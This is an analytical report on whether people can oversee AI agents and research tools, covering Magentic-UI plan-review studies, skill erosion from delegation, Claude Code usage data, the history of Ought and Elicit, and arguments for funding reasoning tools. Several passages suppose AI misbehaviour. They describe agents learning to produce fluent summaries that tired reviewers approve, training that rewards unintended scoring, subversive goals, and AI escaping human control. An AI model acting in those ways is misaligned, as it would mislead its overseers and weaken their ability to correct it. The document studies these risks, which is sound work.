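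Neither survey traced where the companies got their ideas, so an outside study might have influenced a product without credit. Even so, a funder has no successful example from which to estimate *p*, the chance that a product adopts a feature developed outside.

YoloFS suggests that a funder could pay for more tools like it without waiting for a company's approval. Zhong and colleagues connected it to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini themselves, through the hooks these products provide for outside software, and released the code. But users would have to find and install such tools, so *N* would be a small fraction of the number that a change of default reaches. The people who most need protection, those who turn off the prompts, also seem the least likely to install an extra safety tool.

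### What a modest grant would add

None of these researchers credits an AI safety foundation. The US National Science Foundation supported the work on YoloFS. It also supported Michael and Roesner's survey, as did gifts from Microsoft. Yan had no institutional or employer sponsor, and Hossain and colleagues name no funder. Small studies like these get done without money from AI safety foundations, so funding another of the same size might add little.

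Funding could make these experiments larger and more realistic. Repeating the comparison between the log and the consequence screen, with 90 people on each, would cost about $1,800 in participant payments at Yan's rate, plus recruitment fees and staff time. A more useful but more expensive version would hire professionals, make unsafe requests rare and run for weeks. It should also include some false statements of consequences, because a reviewer who trusts a clear summary may approve whatever it describes as harmless. Hossain and colleagues call testing with false statements a necessary next step.

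Such a study has a good chance of producing a clear answer, but it is still unproven as a way to change products. The evidence so far supports showing reviewers the user's original instruction and the relevant history, and it counts against relying on broad rules that mostly require the agent to ask. A company could act on both findings without further research, but the extra information would slow each decision, and agent makers are trying to reduce the time people spend on approvals.

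## Magentic-UI and plan review as a way into human-led work

Users who click through permission prompts still reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them. This is the basis for a hybrid bet that people will start to direct the work if they can shape an agent's plan and take over partway through. Microsoft Research built an interface, Magentic-UI, that lets them do both. Its tests show how people supervise an agent for an hour, but the bet depends on what they do after months of use.

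### Booking a shuttle

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who wants a seat on the next day's shuttle to work. She types her request, and the software drafts a plan as a short list of steps in plain English. She corrects the booking link and specifies the pick-up point, either by editing the steps or by sending a message. The agent starts only when she accepts the plan.

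The agent then works in a browser that she can watch and use. If it picks a seat she doesn't like, she can interrupt, click on another seat herself and hand control back. At payment, the agent asks her to enter her details and approve the booking. Magentic-UI always asks for approval before some actions, such as uploading a file, and never before others, such as scrolling. For those in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. Afterwards, the employee can trace the agent's steps to check the booking, and save the plan for next time.

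Editing the plan and taking over the browser give users much more say than a permission prompt would. Saved plans reduce their involvement, because users can rerun them later without planning anything. Microsoft also told the agent to try everything else before asking the user for help. Mozannar and colleagues do expect human involvement to remain essential for preserving people's agency, but they designed Magentic-UI to get the benefits of oversight with little human effort. Having users lead the work rather than supervise it would be an additional goal for a funder.

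A grant for plan review itself would probably have sped up its development only a little. By 2025, GitHub's Copilot Workspace had editable plans, and OpenAI's deep research tool asked clarifying questions before it started. Microsoft's own researchers built Magentic-UI and released the code, so outsiders can use it for experiments.

### Simulated and real users

The team first tested the agent on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and sometimes writing code. Alone, the agent answered 30.3% correctly. The team then added a simulated user, a second copy of the same model with access to a human-written method for each question. The score rose to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. When the simulated user was instead a stronger model without the written methods, the score was 42.6%.

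Some of the gain came from the simulated user giving answers as well as advice. It supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks and revealed the answer in about 6% of the tasks that the agent answered itself. A little expert help clearly benefits a weak agent, but we can't tell from a simulation whether a person would notice that the agent needs it. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a current model would need help less often.

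Twelve people who were already familiar with AI agents used Magentic-UI for an hour. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes from a website, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They gave it 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five agreed that they would like to use it frequently.

Some of the users' behaviour looked like the beginning of human-led use. Seven edited the plan to add their own preferences, and one described themselves as the pilot and the agent as the co-pilot. People took over the browser to correct the agent, to make a choice themselves, or to follow up something interesting. Mozannar and colleagues note that a better model would remove the need for corrections but not the other two reasons. Agents will go on making fewer mistakes, so a hybrid needs people who take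 over because they want to decide.

Other comments suggested that people might delegate more. Several participants wanted to leave the agent running in the background, and one felt confident doing so because of all the safeguards. Features that let people intervene can therefore also make them comfortable leaving the agent unattended.

### Checking the agent's work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined whether people using Magentic-UI notice the agent's mistakes. Their first study seems to draw on the same twelve sessions, since the tasks and many of the quotations match. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 aquarium calculations. In six of those, the agent couldn't find a youth ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The participants had all accepted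 a plan and could have taken over at any time.

The team next showed twelve people three kinds of summary of tasks the agent had finished. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the gap could partly reflect their difficulty. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. That is a problem for plan review, because an agent can carry out a sensible plan badly, and approving the plan could make the user less suspicious of the result.

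For the last study, the team linked the requirements and assumptions to the agent's full record. Twelve new participants each checked eight results, half of them wrong. They checked four with Magentic-UI's ordinary display and four with the new one. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages and averages.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Results judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
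| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of wrong results with both displays. The new display scored two points higher overall because two people rejected correct results with the ordinary one. The new display may have helped people find errors about 40 seconds sooner, though the 95% interval for that difference includes zero.

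The rise in confidence is more worrying, because someone who is surer of a wrong answer has less reason to check it again. The size of the rise is very uncertain, since it rests on eleven wrong acceptances with each display and its interval only just excludes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements caused it. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. A finished product could use a separate model to check the claims, but that model would also make mistakes.

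All the participants worked for one large technology company and had used agents before. They could open a browser and redo the task, which may have narrowed the gap between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so ordinary users may catch fewer errors than the participants did. Participants in the study checked finished answers, so the result may not apply to editing a plan beforehand. Some asked to change the requirements and have the agent act on them, which would make the display more like a tool for directing the work.

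### Whether supervising erodes the skills it needs

These studies lasted an hour, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight gets worse with prolonged use, because supervising an agent weakens the skills that supervision requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared when the system fails. A programmer who only approves an agent's changes has fewer reasons to look for evidence or compare solutions. Over time she gets worse at recognising a bad change, so she depends on the agent more.

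Training could make the problem worse. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues raise this possibility but don't claim to have observed it.

They propose several ways to keep people thinking. Users could record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "Which assumption does your approval rest on?" They could also regularly do the underlying task without AI. Employers could stop rewarding sheer output and make sure the person who checks the work doesn't benefit from approving it.

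Having users record their own view before they see the AI's seems especially relevant to hybrids. Magentic-UI shows users the agent's draft plan before they have written anything, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. An interface could ask for the user's rough plan first and then let the agent suggest changes. This would cost little to build, but some users would resent the extra work.

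Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, but reply that agents are improving too quickly for us to count on that. The research they cite covers many kinds of AI use, so their general warning has more support than the specific claim that supervising an agent causes the damage.

A randomised trial at Anthropic offers a partial test. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year (InfoQ, 2026). They completed two tasks with Trio, a library for running several operations at once, and then took a quiz.

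Anthropic reports that the group with AI assistance averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging, the skill of working out when code is wrong and why, which people need when they supervise a coding agent.

Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it generate the code scored below 40%. This fits the idea that human-led use protects understanding. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked conceptual questions may already have been more eager to learn. Researchers would have to assign the style of use at random to show that it affects scores.

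The trial is good evidence that beginners who delegate can fail to learn what they would later need as supervisors. It is much weaker evidence about experts, because it measured how well people learned something new in a single session rather than the loss of an old skill over years. An experienced programmer might lose her skills slowly, or keep them by correcting the agent.

Records of AI use may not show how much someone is learning. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) examined competitive programmers' practice records for signs of AI help, such as fewer attempts per solved problem. Among people who started competing in the AI era and reached the International Collegiate Programming Contest, those whose records shifted most towards these signs tended to perform better without AI. Yao attributes this to the qualifying process, which filters out people who let AI replace their practice.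 Two programmers can therefore produce the same work with AI but have learned very different amounts, and only a test without AI would show the difference.

### What happens as users gain experience

The most relevant data on behaviour come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.) Anthropic interprets these increases as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

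That reading is plausible, but people can supervise an agent well without leading the work. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People interrupted to take the next step themselves in only 7% of cases, and because they had received enough help to continue alone in another 7%. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they take the work back in roughly one in eighty turns.

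The figures also compare people at different stages rather than following the same group over time. They cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked delegating may have given up long before that. Users who no longer stop at each prompt have more reason to interrupt, so a higher interruption rate doesn't prove that they are paying closer attention. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have needed to step in less as the agent improved.

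Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looks more directly at who leads. It used a model to list the important decisions in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The model attributed to users about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

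By this measure, many users already set the direction without a hybrid interface. But human-led use also requires them to understand the result, and a transcript can't show whether they do. Delegating execution isn't a sign of failure. An expert's prompt set off about 12 actions on average, compared with five for a novice's, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. An expert who tells the agent exactly what to do and knows how to judge the outcome may be leading even if she writes none of the code.

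Familiarity with the project also seems to affect how developers work with agents. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) compared core and peripheral developers across 6,819 accepted pull requests written by agents. Core developers mostly delegated documentation and testing, and more often suggested alternative solutions in review. Peripheral developers tended to merge changes even when verification was incomplete. Since the study left out rejected changes and didn't follow developers over time, we can't tell whether working with agents leads anyone to work more like the core group.

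There is also a reason to expect oversight features to increase delegation. When *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked 203 developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, over half of the responses were about making agents bounded, observable or reversible, which good oversight features do. The amount of autonomy developers gave agents also varied far more from person to person than from activity to activity. Delegation may therefore be largely a personal habit that would be hard to change with a new screen.

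*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a framework for studying how people supervise coding agents, also predicts that users may move from directing agents towards approving or merely observing their work. It leaves the effects on skill and understanding to later research. The evidence on behaviour so far suggests better-informed supervision in some cases and more delegation in others, with little sign that users move towards leading the work.

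### How to tell whether a hybrid works

A hybrid could have three outcomes. Users might lead more, as the funder hopes. They might remain supervisors who check the agent's work competently but leave most of the direction to it. Or they might learn to delegate everything, including judging whether the work is good.

Approval and interruption rates can't distinguish these outcomes. An expert may approve everything automatically because she has specified the task precisely and will test the result, and someone else may do the same because he has stopped caring. The funder needs to know who makes the planning decisions, whether users catch mistakes, and what they can do without the agent.

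| Outcome after several months | User's share of planning decisions | Planted errors caught | Performance without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users lead more | Rises | Holds steady or rises | Holds steady or rises |
| Users stay supervisors | Changes little | Holds steady | May hold steady or decline |
| Users delegate everything | Falls | Falls | Probably falls |

Anthropic's way of classifying decisions could supply the first measure if it distinguished choices the user proposed from those the user merely accepted. Otherwise, clicking "accept" on a complete plan could count as leadership. For the second measure, researchers could plant errors in both plans and finished work. For the third, they could ask people to explain a result and then modify it without AI.

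These measurements need a comparison group, because people change as they gain experience and as the agents improve. A trial could randomly assign new users to an ordinary agent, one that drafts a plan they can edit, as Magentic-UI does, or one that first asks for their own plan. It should follow them for at least six months and also test those who stop using the agent. If 5% of people with the ordinary agent moved to human-led use and 10% did with one of the other designs, the trial would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with the twelve participants in each study of Magentic-UI.

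The answer would supply *r*, the share of users who move to human-led work, in the formula for a hybrid bet. If a hybrid reached a million people and 1% moved, 10,000 people would be leading their own work, more than with a reasoning tool that has a few thousand users. But *r* counts only moves that the interface caused, and it could be negative, because a reassuring interface might persuade people to hand over work they would otherwise have led themselves.

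An agent company could run this trial most easily, since it can assign interfaces at random and already holds the usage logs. An outside funder could pay for the tests without AI on condition that the company publishes the results. Researchers could also run the trial independently with Magentic-UI's open-source code, but they would have to persuade people to keep using a prototype for months. Only five of the twelve people who tried it wanted to use it often.

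## Ought and Elicit, from oversight research to a research tool

Elicit, a tool for finding and summarising scientific papers, began as research on how people could supervise AI on hard questions, whereas Magentic-UI began as an agent whose designers gave users more say over it. The nonprofit Ought did that research with philanthropic money from 2018, built Elicit, and turned it into a separate company in 2023. By early 2025 Elicit reported more than 400,000 users a month. Funders who hope to create augmentation tools can study Elicit as one that has lasted, though it now sells agents too.

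### Splitting questions into parts

In May 2018, Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $525,000 grant to Ought, which former Stanford researcher Andreas Stuhlmüller had recently founded. According to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)*, Ought wanted to organise the work of people and algorithms so that the combined system would stay aligned with human interests, even as the algorithms did much more of the work.

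Ought's method was factored cognition, splitting a hard question into smaller ones that a person can answer or check separately. Someone who can't judge whether a fifty-page report is right may still be able to judge whether one of the papers it cites is a randomised trial. Some questions are harder to split. Deciding whether a body of evidence is convincing, for example, requires judging all of it together, and that judgment can be wrong even if the answer to every smaller question is right.

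Ought later made a more general argument for supervising the process and not only the outcome. Developers can train a system end to end by rewarding good final answers, or they can build it from steps that people understand and supervise each one. Supervising the steps helps when the result is hard to judge. In an extreme case, such as a forecast for 2050, nobody can grade the result in time to correct the system. Ought hoped that process supervision would also, in the long run, avoid the alignment risks of end-to-end training, such as a system that learns to score well in ways nobody intended. Ought claimed almost no new ideas and gave most of the credit to the researchers Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato.

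One reservation published alongside the argument is that people have limited time to supervise AI and might do better to spend it specifying the outcome than improving a complicated series of steps. Users also can't fully inspect the steps. Byun and Stuhlmüller describe building Elicit with large language models after OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, and a user can inspect what goes into such a model and what comes out, but not what happens in between. As models improve, it becomes tempting to give each one a larger step, which leaves the user less to inspect.

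### A question about lithium

Suppose a psychiatrist wants to know how well lithium treats bipolar depression in adults, a question that Elicit took from a published review to test its software. A chatbot might reply that lithium helps somewhat. She couldn't tell from that answer alone whether the chatbot had overlooked a large trial or included one on teenagers.

Elicit divides the job into steps. It searches for candidate papers, screens their abstracts and then their full texts against her criteria, puts details such as dose and outcome into a table, and writes a report that cites a source for each claim. It also records each screening decision. If she sees that it excluded a trial because some patients were under 18, she can open the paper, find separate results for the adults, and put the trial back.

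When the psychiatrist corrects the AI's mistake, she also improves her own review. She can check the table of doses and outcomes against the papers, and she would have needed such a table anyway to compare the trials. A programmer has no further use for a permission prompt once he has answered it, so he has little reason to read it carefully. The psychiatrist needs the intermediate results for her own work, which seems to me a stronger reason to look at them than any warning on a screen.

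 She can still skip straight to the report, however, and the record can't show her a paper that the search never found.

In October 2023 Elicit set a stricter standard for transparency, which requires the displayed reasoning to be a faithful account of what produced the model's answer. Citations alone don't meet it, because the psychiatrist can use them to confirm that a paper supports a sentence, but not to find out why the model relied on that paper instead of one that disagreed.

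### How accurate the steps are

The potential saving in researchers' time is large. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* reports that a systematic review in medicine typically takes 10 to 14 months, and that two or three researchers may have to screen tens of thousands of papers.

In May 2026 Elicit reported that a single search found 95% of the studies included in 888 reviews by Cochrane, a leading producer of medical reviews. It also reported that its screening kept 97% of the relevant papers at the abstract stage and 99.5% at the full-text stage. The screening rejected 93% of the irrelevant abstracts but only 70% of the unsuitable full texts, so a person still has to remove the rest. The company reported that pairs of human reviewers keep 98% of relevant papers and reject 69% of irrelevant ones.

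Misses accumulate from one step to the next. If they are independent, about 92% of the relevant studies get through the search and both rounds of screening. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a conference abstract on a test with the same number of Cochrane reviews, reports 7,532 included studies, or about 8.5 per review. At those rates, an unsupervised run would miss roughly seven studies in every ten reviews. Many of these would not change a review's conclusion, but one large trial can. The test also treats the published reviews as the correct answer, so any study that Elicit found and Cochrane missed does not count in Elicit's favor.

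Outside evaluations are less favourable. AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of research on AI search tools, summarises comparisons between Elicit and the searches used for completed reviews. A higher proportion of the papers Elicit returned were relevant, but it found fewer relevant papers overall. Elicit's results also varied when people repeated a search. Elicit has since added keyword searches that anyone can reproduce, and some of the comparisons may predate its current search.

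Bianchi and Vogt (2025) tested how well Elicit extracts data from randomised trials and concluded that a person needs to verify the results. In the column the psychiatrist cares about most, the effect of the treatment, 95% of Elicit's entries matched only partly.

### From grants to investors

Open Philanthropy said it made its first grant to Ought because it considered the research important and neglected, found the plan flexible, and saw minor signs that the organisation was well run. It also trusted the judgment of Christiano, one of its technical advisers, who was enthusiastic and made a grant of his own. It expected to lean strongly towards renewal if the research looked impressive, and considered other measures of success less important. The grant was therefore meant to fund research rather than to reach users. The product still followed from Ought's original plan, which was to build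 prototypes and move towards applications if the research went well.

Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* records two further grants. Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* gives a figure $260,000 lower for the second. Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2018)*, a second-hand compilation of grant records, lists another, much larger grant for building Elicit.

| Date | Funding | Amount | Source |
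|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Grant to Ought | $525,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2019 | Grant to Ought, over two years | $1,000,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | Grant to Ought | $1,593,333 or $1,333,333 | Open Philanthropy; Good Ventures |
| May 2022 | Grant for building Elicit | $5 million | Longterm Wiki |
| January 2023 | Grant for general support | $358,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| September 2023 | Seed investment in Elicit | $9 million | Elicit |
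| February 2025 | Series A investment, at a $100 million valuation | $22 million | Elicit |

Ought had considered other sources of income. In *AMA Ought*, a public question session, it described experiments with donations from researchers and the possibility of charging organisations to run Elicit on their own documents. Its board eventually sold the intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. Ought (2023) argued that the sale would let Elicit raise money and grow. Most of the staff moved to the new company, and Ought kept a stake in it.

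The board members were Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Ought stated that they had no conflicts of interest in the new company, and the board used an independent valuation. Still, Christiano had advised the funder and given money himself before helping to approve the sale, so his support at all three stages counts as only one person's endorsement.

The grants in the table total $8.2 million to $8.5 million, and investors later put in $31 million. Philanthropy probably made the most difference at the beginning. In 2018 Ought had no product, GPT-3 was two years away, and few investors would have paid for research on deliberation. Once there were capable language models, other companies also built literature tools, including Consensus and Undermind. Researchers would probably have had something similar without Ought, so a funder can't count every month of Elicit's use as a gain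 from the grants.

Elicit reported over 200,000 users a month in September 2023 and over 400,000 in February 2025. In October 2026 the company's home page, *AI for research & decision-making*, said "over 5 million researchers" trusted Elicit. That figure isn't monthly, so it doesn't show whether regular use has continued to grow.

### Elicit adds agents

In December 2025, Elicit released a test version of its first research agents to paying customers (Elicit, 2025). The agents ask clarifying questions, turn the request into a systematic program of research and run it. In August 2026, Elicit introduced a broader agent that also analyses data and prepares slides. The following month, Annamalai (2026) announced in *Introducing Routines* that the agent could work on a daily or weekly schedule. The psychiatrist could now have Elicit update her lithium review every Monday. She would edit the agent's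 proposed instructions beforehand and could inspect its sources afterwards, much as she might supervise any other agent.

Since July 2026, customers have also been able to use Elicit inside Claude and ChatGPT, or connect it to their own software. Elicit presents this as an extension of factored cognition, because an agent can call the search, screening and extraction steps separately. But in two of its customer stories, people do less of the work. In one, a healthcare agency stopped manually reviewing every search after testing the results. In the other, a doctoral student highlights a claim in his draft, and a coding agent uses Elicit to find papers and insert the citations.

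The second example recalls a worry someone raised in Ought's question session, that better literature search could strengthen confirmation bias. A student who looks for papers only after writing a claim may find support for it without learning what other papers found. Other customers, though, seem to want to stay involved. Elicit reports that a patent attorney prefers the tool because he can review the process as it goes.

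General research agents from large developers now compete with Elicit for the same work, though Elicit's published figures don't show whether it has lost users to them. Elicit has responded partly with comparisons it ran itself. In a test on pharmaceutical decisions, its agent covered 76.7% of the key considerations, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 covered 68.8%. That test measures whether the advice mentions the right considerations, not whether anyone made a better decision. *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, 2026) reports that Elicit found 60.3% of the relevant papers within 50 results on a standard biomedical test, while the best of four web search services found 40.3%.

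Elicit has also specialised. Its *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an investor update, explains that AI has improved fastest on tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as programming. Elicit therefore concentrates on making harder tasks easier to check. By then it had agreements with about six of the twenty largest drug companies and had chosen health economics, which estimates whether a drug is worth its cost, as its main market.

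Ought had split questions so that people could supervise AI. According to the update, Elicit now expects to work more on making tasks "easier to verify for the model", because models can do more work when they can check themselves. Such checks could catch errors a tired reader would miss, but the user would then depend on a model's judgment of its own work or another model's.

### The founders' case for safety

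In October 2023 Elicit gave two reasons why its work should make AI safer. The first was that better reasoning would improve alignment research, AI policy and high-stakes decisions generally. The second was that a successful product would show that process-based systems work. Users would learn to demand transparency and companies to provide it, and the labs that build large models would support them. In a 2024 post, Elicit used the term "alignment windfalls" for safer designs that also bring immediate commercial value.

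So far there is more evidence of Elicit's commercial value than of its safety benefits. Drug companies pay for the product, which suggests that customers value evidence they can trace. But Elicit acknowledges that health economics is not the most central field for managing the arrival of advanced AI. Much of the work in that field is persuading authorities that a drug is worthwhile. Elicit suggests that also helping regulators would raise the standard of reasoning on both sides. It chose the field partly because it can't start with problems that bring in too little revenue, a constraint that Ought didn't have under its grants.

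The hoped-for influence on large developers is harder to find. Claude and ChatGPT users can add Elicit as an outside tool, but that doesn't require Anthropic or OpenAI to train their models differently. In January 2025 Elicit was still arguing that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could not deliver safe long-term intelligence. Even if developers had since moved towards supervising steps, Elicit would be hard to credit, because Christiano and Uesato had developed the main ideas independently of the product.

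Open Philanthropy's accounts of its three grants explain why it made them but don't assess what they achieved. Its two renewals suggest it was satisfied with the research, given the condition it had set in 2018, although it made both before Elicit became a company. After the sale, Ought expected to do very little for several years and might resume only if Elicit returned profits, so a funder who wanted the original oversight research to continue independently would have had to fund another group.

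## The AI for Human Reasoning fellowship and the argument behind it

Ought spent years on one line of research before investors took over its product. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), an incubator for new organisations, spread its money more widely, paying about 30 people to spend twelve weeks building tools that might help others reason and cooperate. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published four months earlier, makes the fullest case for this kind of grant. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote it. Cotton-Barratt was on Ought's board when it sold Elicit.

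### Why a few months might matter

Forethought expects companies to build most valuable AI applications soon after the technology allows, so a grant is unlikely to bring one forward by decades. But money and talent are still flowing into AI because there are more good opportunities than people pursuing them, so a funder can still speed some applications up. A grant may bring an obviously profitable or fashionable application forward by only weeks or months. The gain could be many months or even years for an application that earns little, is hard to imagine in advance, or faces an obstacle outside the technology itself.

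Small gains can matter because they may change the order in which dangerous and protective capabilities arrive. Suppose AI that can help someone design a dangerous virus will arrive in June, and software that recognises such designs will reach DNA suppliers in September. Without a grant, people would have three months to design such a virus before suppliers could recognise it. A grant that speeds up the software by four months would put it in place in May, before the AI is available.

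Reversing the order isn't always the best use of four months, though. If an attack is equally likely in any unprotected month, cutting a year-long gap to eight months prevents more harm than closing a three-month gap. The order matters most when the damage would be quick or permanent, as it might be if AI systems escaped human control before anyone could detect it. A reasoning tool usually needs to be ready before a particular decision is made, such as a forecasting tool meant to help a government decide whether to sign a treaty.

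The argument also relies on builders not needing anyone's consent. Slowing down a dangerous technology is hard because when one investor withdraws, another can step in, but a single team can speed up a useful technology and few people will object. This gives reasoning tools an advantage over features for commercial agents, which usually need the company's cooperation. However, reasoning tools still need users, and builders have to persuade them one at a time or through their employers.

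People building harmful tools have the same freedom. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help a small group gain and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort others with credible threats. A funder acting alone therefore has to assess these risks independently.

There are ways to speed up an AI application besides building it. Someone who wants AI that catches bad decisions could pay for a dataset of past mistakes, or for a benchmark that developers would then compete on. A better interface may help more if people find the existing tool hard to use, and some institutions need time to prepare before they can adopt a tool.

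### The 30 percent claim

Forethought concludes that perhaps 30% of people in the existential risk field should already be making such tools a focus. It thinks the right share could easily be more than half by the time these applications are a big deal. It argues that the work is underexplored and could direct very large amounts of machine labour, and that builders can work in parallel, whereas people in politics compete for influence over a few decisions. These are good reasons to move some people into the area, but the 30% is a rough judgement that Forethought doesn't derive from them.

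It also covers much more than augmentation tools. Forethought's list includes forecasting and fact-checking, which can help people reason, but also automated negotiation, treaty verification, information security, screening for pandemic pathogens and the automation of AI safety research. Someone could accept the argument and spend all the money on agents that do alignment research with little human involvement. The 30% is therefore weak support for funding tools that keep people doing the thinking.

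### How the money could be wasted

One of the main objections Forethought raises to its own proposal is that the market may cancel out a grant's effect. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, and a project that fills a remaining gap may only displace work that a company would soon have done. The application's development then returns to the path it would have taken without the grant, unless the funder keeps paying. Forethought replies that the market could take a year or two to adjust, and that funders can choose applications with weak commercial incentives. It adds that funders can demonstrate a tool's value so that companies start building more like it.

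It is hard to follow both pieces of advice at once. A tool with weak commercial incentives may need grants for as long as anyone uses it, while a tool that companies rush to copy was more likely to attract those companies without a grant. A demonstration helps most when there is demand that nobody has noticed yet, but a funder can't easily recognise such a case beforehand.

Later AI could also make the work trivial. If a team spends a year building software by hand that a future coding agent could write in an afternoon, the only benefit of the grant is having the software sooner. Forethought suggests favouring work that will be slow to automate, such as work that needs human input or biological experiments. Collecting expert judgements for a dataset would fit that description better than writing an app.

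Finally, changes in technology may make a project's work obsolete. Deep learning did this to earlier machine translation tools, and prompts tuned to one language model may be useless with its successor. Forethought suggests aiming for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict, or building things that should stay useful when methods change, such as good datasets.

This is sensible advice, but it weakens one of the main reasons for funding augmentation tools early. A gain that lasts a few months is unlikely to make human-led use the norm, so Δq, the term for that effect in the grant formula, would be close to zero. The case for the grant would then depend on how much the tool helped its users while the gain lasted.

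Forethought also considers a different drawback: better applications might speed up AI in general. It expects almost no effect from something like a negotiation tool, which might add to the hype around AI and attract investment but would also draw talented people away from other AI work. Automating research in one area could have larger effects, because the methods may help to automate research in others. A funder would have to weigh any such speed-up against the benefit of having the application sooner.

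### Applications or paradigms

A funder who wants a lasting effect might do better to support a paradigm, a basic way of building AI, than an application. Developers build on the foundations available to them, so early funding could influence what they make long after it is spent. Some paradigms also look much safer than others. Forethought prefers agents built from visible steps, and it thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to introduce subversive goals than a method that puts no direct pressure on a system's planning.

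However, one paradigm may win whatever a foundation does, and the companies behind the dominant paradigm may have far more money. Forethought thinks the realistic opportunity is to invest enough in a promising early paradigm to give it a serious chance. It is more doubtful about continuing to fund a paradigm that would already have taken off if it were going to. Pushing a paradigm may also speed up overall AI progress more than building an application would, and some safe-looking paradigms may never work well enough to compete.

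Applications have roughly the opposite strengths. A small team can finish one and find out within months whether users want it. Most are too far from core AI research to speed it up much. But their effects are less likely to last, for the reasons above. FLF's fellowship mostly funded applications, while LawZero is betting on a paradigm with Scientist AI, its attempt to build a non-agentic alternative to today's systems.

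### Twelve weeks of prototypes

The announcement of the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* said that it "could be decisive in averting existential risk". The fellowship ran from 14 July to 3 October 2025. Each fellow received a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000, access to a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area and expert advice. Stipends for the roughly 30 fellows totalled $0.75 million to $1.5 million, excluding office and staff costs. Even the higher figure is slightly less than Ought's first two grants combined.

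Twelve weeks is enough to build a prototype and learn whether it deserves more work. At the end, FLF invited fellows to present their projects to potential funders, and in some cases it offered further support or help with starting an organisation. Most prototypes come to nothing, so it makes sense to judge such a programme by its few best projects. In the comments on a later Forethought newsletter, someone replying on behalf of the programme said that several of the 2025 projects were continuing, several of them with FLF's support. It was still uncertain whether there would be another fellowship.

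The project with the largest known audience was Nathan Young's program that writes fact-checks for X, described in *World's First AI Community Note*. X's Community Notes system lets volunteers attach short corrections to posts. When enough users request a note on a post, X may send the post to the program. One model searches the web, and another drafts a note, checks that the linked page supports it and filters out weak attempts. Like volunteers' notes, the program's notes are shown publicly only if human raters with different political views find them helpful.

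Young instructed the model to supply facts and leave the conclusion to the reader. For a 2025 rumour that Donald Trump had died, a good note would mention that he had been seen golfing on 29 August and link to Reuters, whereas a bad one would declare the claim false. This is a modest example of AI helping people to reason, although the reader may only glance at the note.

People saw the program's notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks, and one of the notes was the first AI-written note that X's raters approved. Young still called his note writer "mediocre", and X was sending it only a very small fraction of the eligible posts. He hoped to raise money for an organisation that would continue the work. He doubted that he would have done the work without funding from FLF and, separately, the investor Jaan Tallinn.

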